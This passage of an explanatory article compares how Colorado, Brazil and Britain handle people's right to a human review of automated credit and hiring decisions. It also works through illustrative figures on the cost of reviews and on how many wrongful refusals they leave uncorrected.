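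According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office also told companies that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wasn't satisfied, because the statement doesn't bind the office later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules are published before the first obligations begin. Failing that, it suggested phasing in the duties, starting with the most important, and gave human review as an example.

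The Chamber reasonably argues that companies need time to prepare, since they have to train reviewers before they can offer reviews. But the court order already gives companies some of the time they wanted, and applicants refused in the meantime get nothing in return for the delay.

### Brazil removes the person from the review

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a natural person review a decision based solely on automated processing. A presidential decree removed the words "by a natural person" before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore part of the requirement in 2019 by letting the data protection authority decide when a person had to carry out the review. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that provision, and the veto stood.

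The president argued that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit-risk analysis. According to the veto message, this would reduce the credit available to consumers and could even affect inflation and monetary policy.

Critics replied that a second program may repeat the first one's mistake. That depends on the mistake. If a lender removes the stranger's debts from the machinist's file and runs the same model again, the machinist will probably get the loan. In the parental leave case, running the model again on the same income will produce the same answer.

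The law required a person to check a refusal only if the applicant asked, so the economic argument is weaker than it would be if every refusal had to be checked. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, 1% of those applicants request a review, and each review costs £15. The total is £15,000, or 15 pence per refusal, which is hardly enough to reduce the supply of credit. The cost would be much higher if claims companies began sending requests in bulk for a fee. A legislature could deal with that by limiting repeated or groundless requests, while still requiring a person to carry out the reviews.

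### Britain permits more automation

Britain kept the right to human review but made automated decisions easier to justify. Until recently, a British company needed one of the GDPR's three exceptions to leave a significant decision entirely to software. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that general restriction, so companies can now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data, including their own legitimate interests. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions involving sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

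Companies still have to tell people about such decisions and let them present their views, contest the result and obtain human intervention. In law, the machinist has much the same right to a review as before. The main difference is that the lender no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract.

The change probably matters more in hiring than in lending. A lender could usually argue that a quick automated decision was necessary for the loan contract. An employer that automatically rejected hundreds of applicants had a weaker argument, because a person could have read the CVs. Employers can now rely on their legitimate interest in filling vacancies efficiently, as long as that interest outweighs the effect on applicants and they provide the safeguards.

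The government argued that the old rules were unclear and discouraged useful automation. Civil-liberties groups such as the Open Rights Group objected that the Act shifts the burden to the people affected, who must notice and challenge a bad decision. The objection is strongest where people seldom learn why they were rejected. A job applicant may hear nothing, while a borrower usually knows about a refusal and has some idea of what might be wrong.

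### Counting requests and changed decisions

Review on request can replace human review before a refusal only if enough wrongly refused people ask for it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, of whom 700 read the notice, 140 suspect a particular mistake and 70 request a review. A reviewer who corrects 60% of those 70 cases would help 42 people. The lender could truthfully advertise that most requests succeed, although 958 wrong refusals would still stand.

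The success rate alone is therefore as poor a guide as the overruling rate. It can be high because only people with very strong cases ask for a review. A regulator would also need to know how many refusals and review requests there were, how many requests the company declined to review, and how the loans approved after a review turned out.

Colorado's law won't automatically produce these figures. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on the lawsuits filed and the chances companies received to correct violations, but the law doesn't require the report to cover requests for review or changed decisions. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, so the attorney general may be able to get some of the numbers from them.

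A lender could test how many wrong refusals its usual notice leaves uncorrected. It could send that notice to a random half of its refused applicants, and send the other half one that names the entries that lowered their score and what the score would have been without them. If more people in the second group asked for a review and won, the difference would be the minimum number of wrong refusals left uncorrected in the first group.
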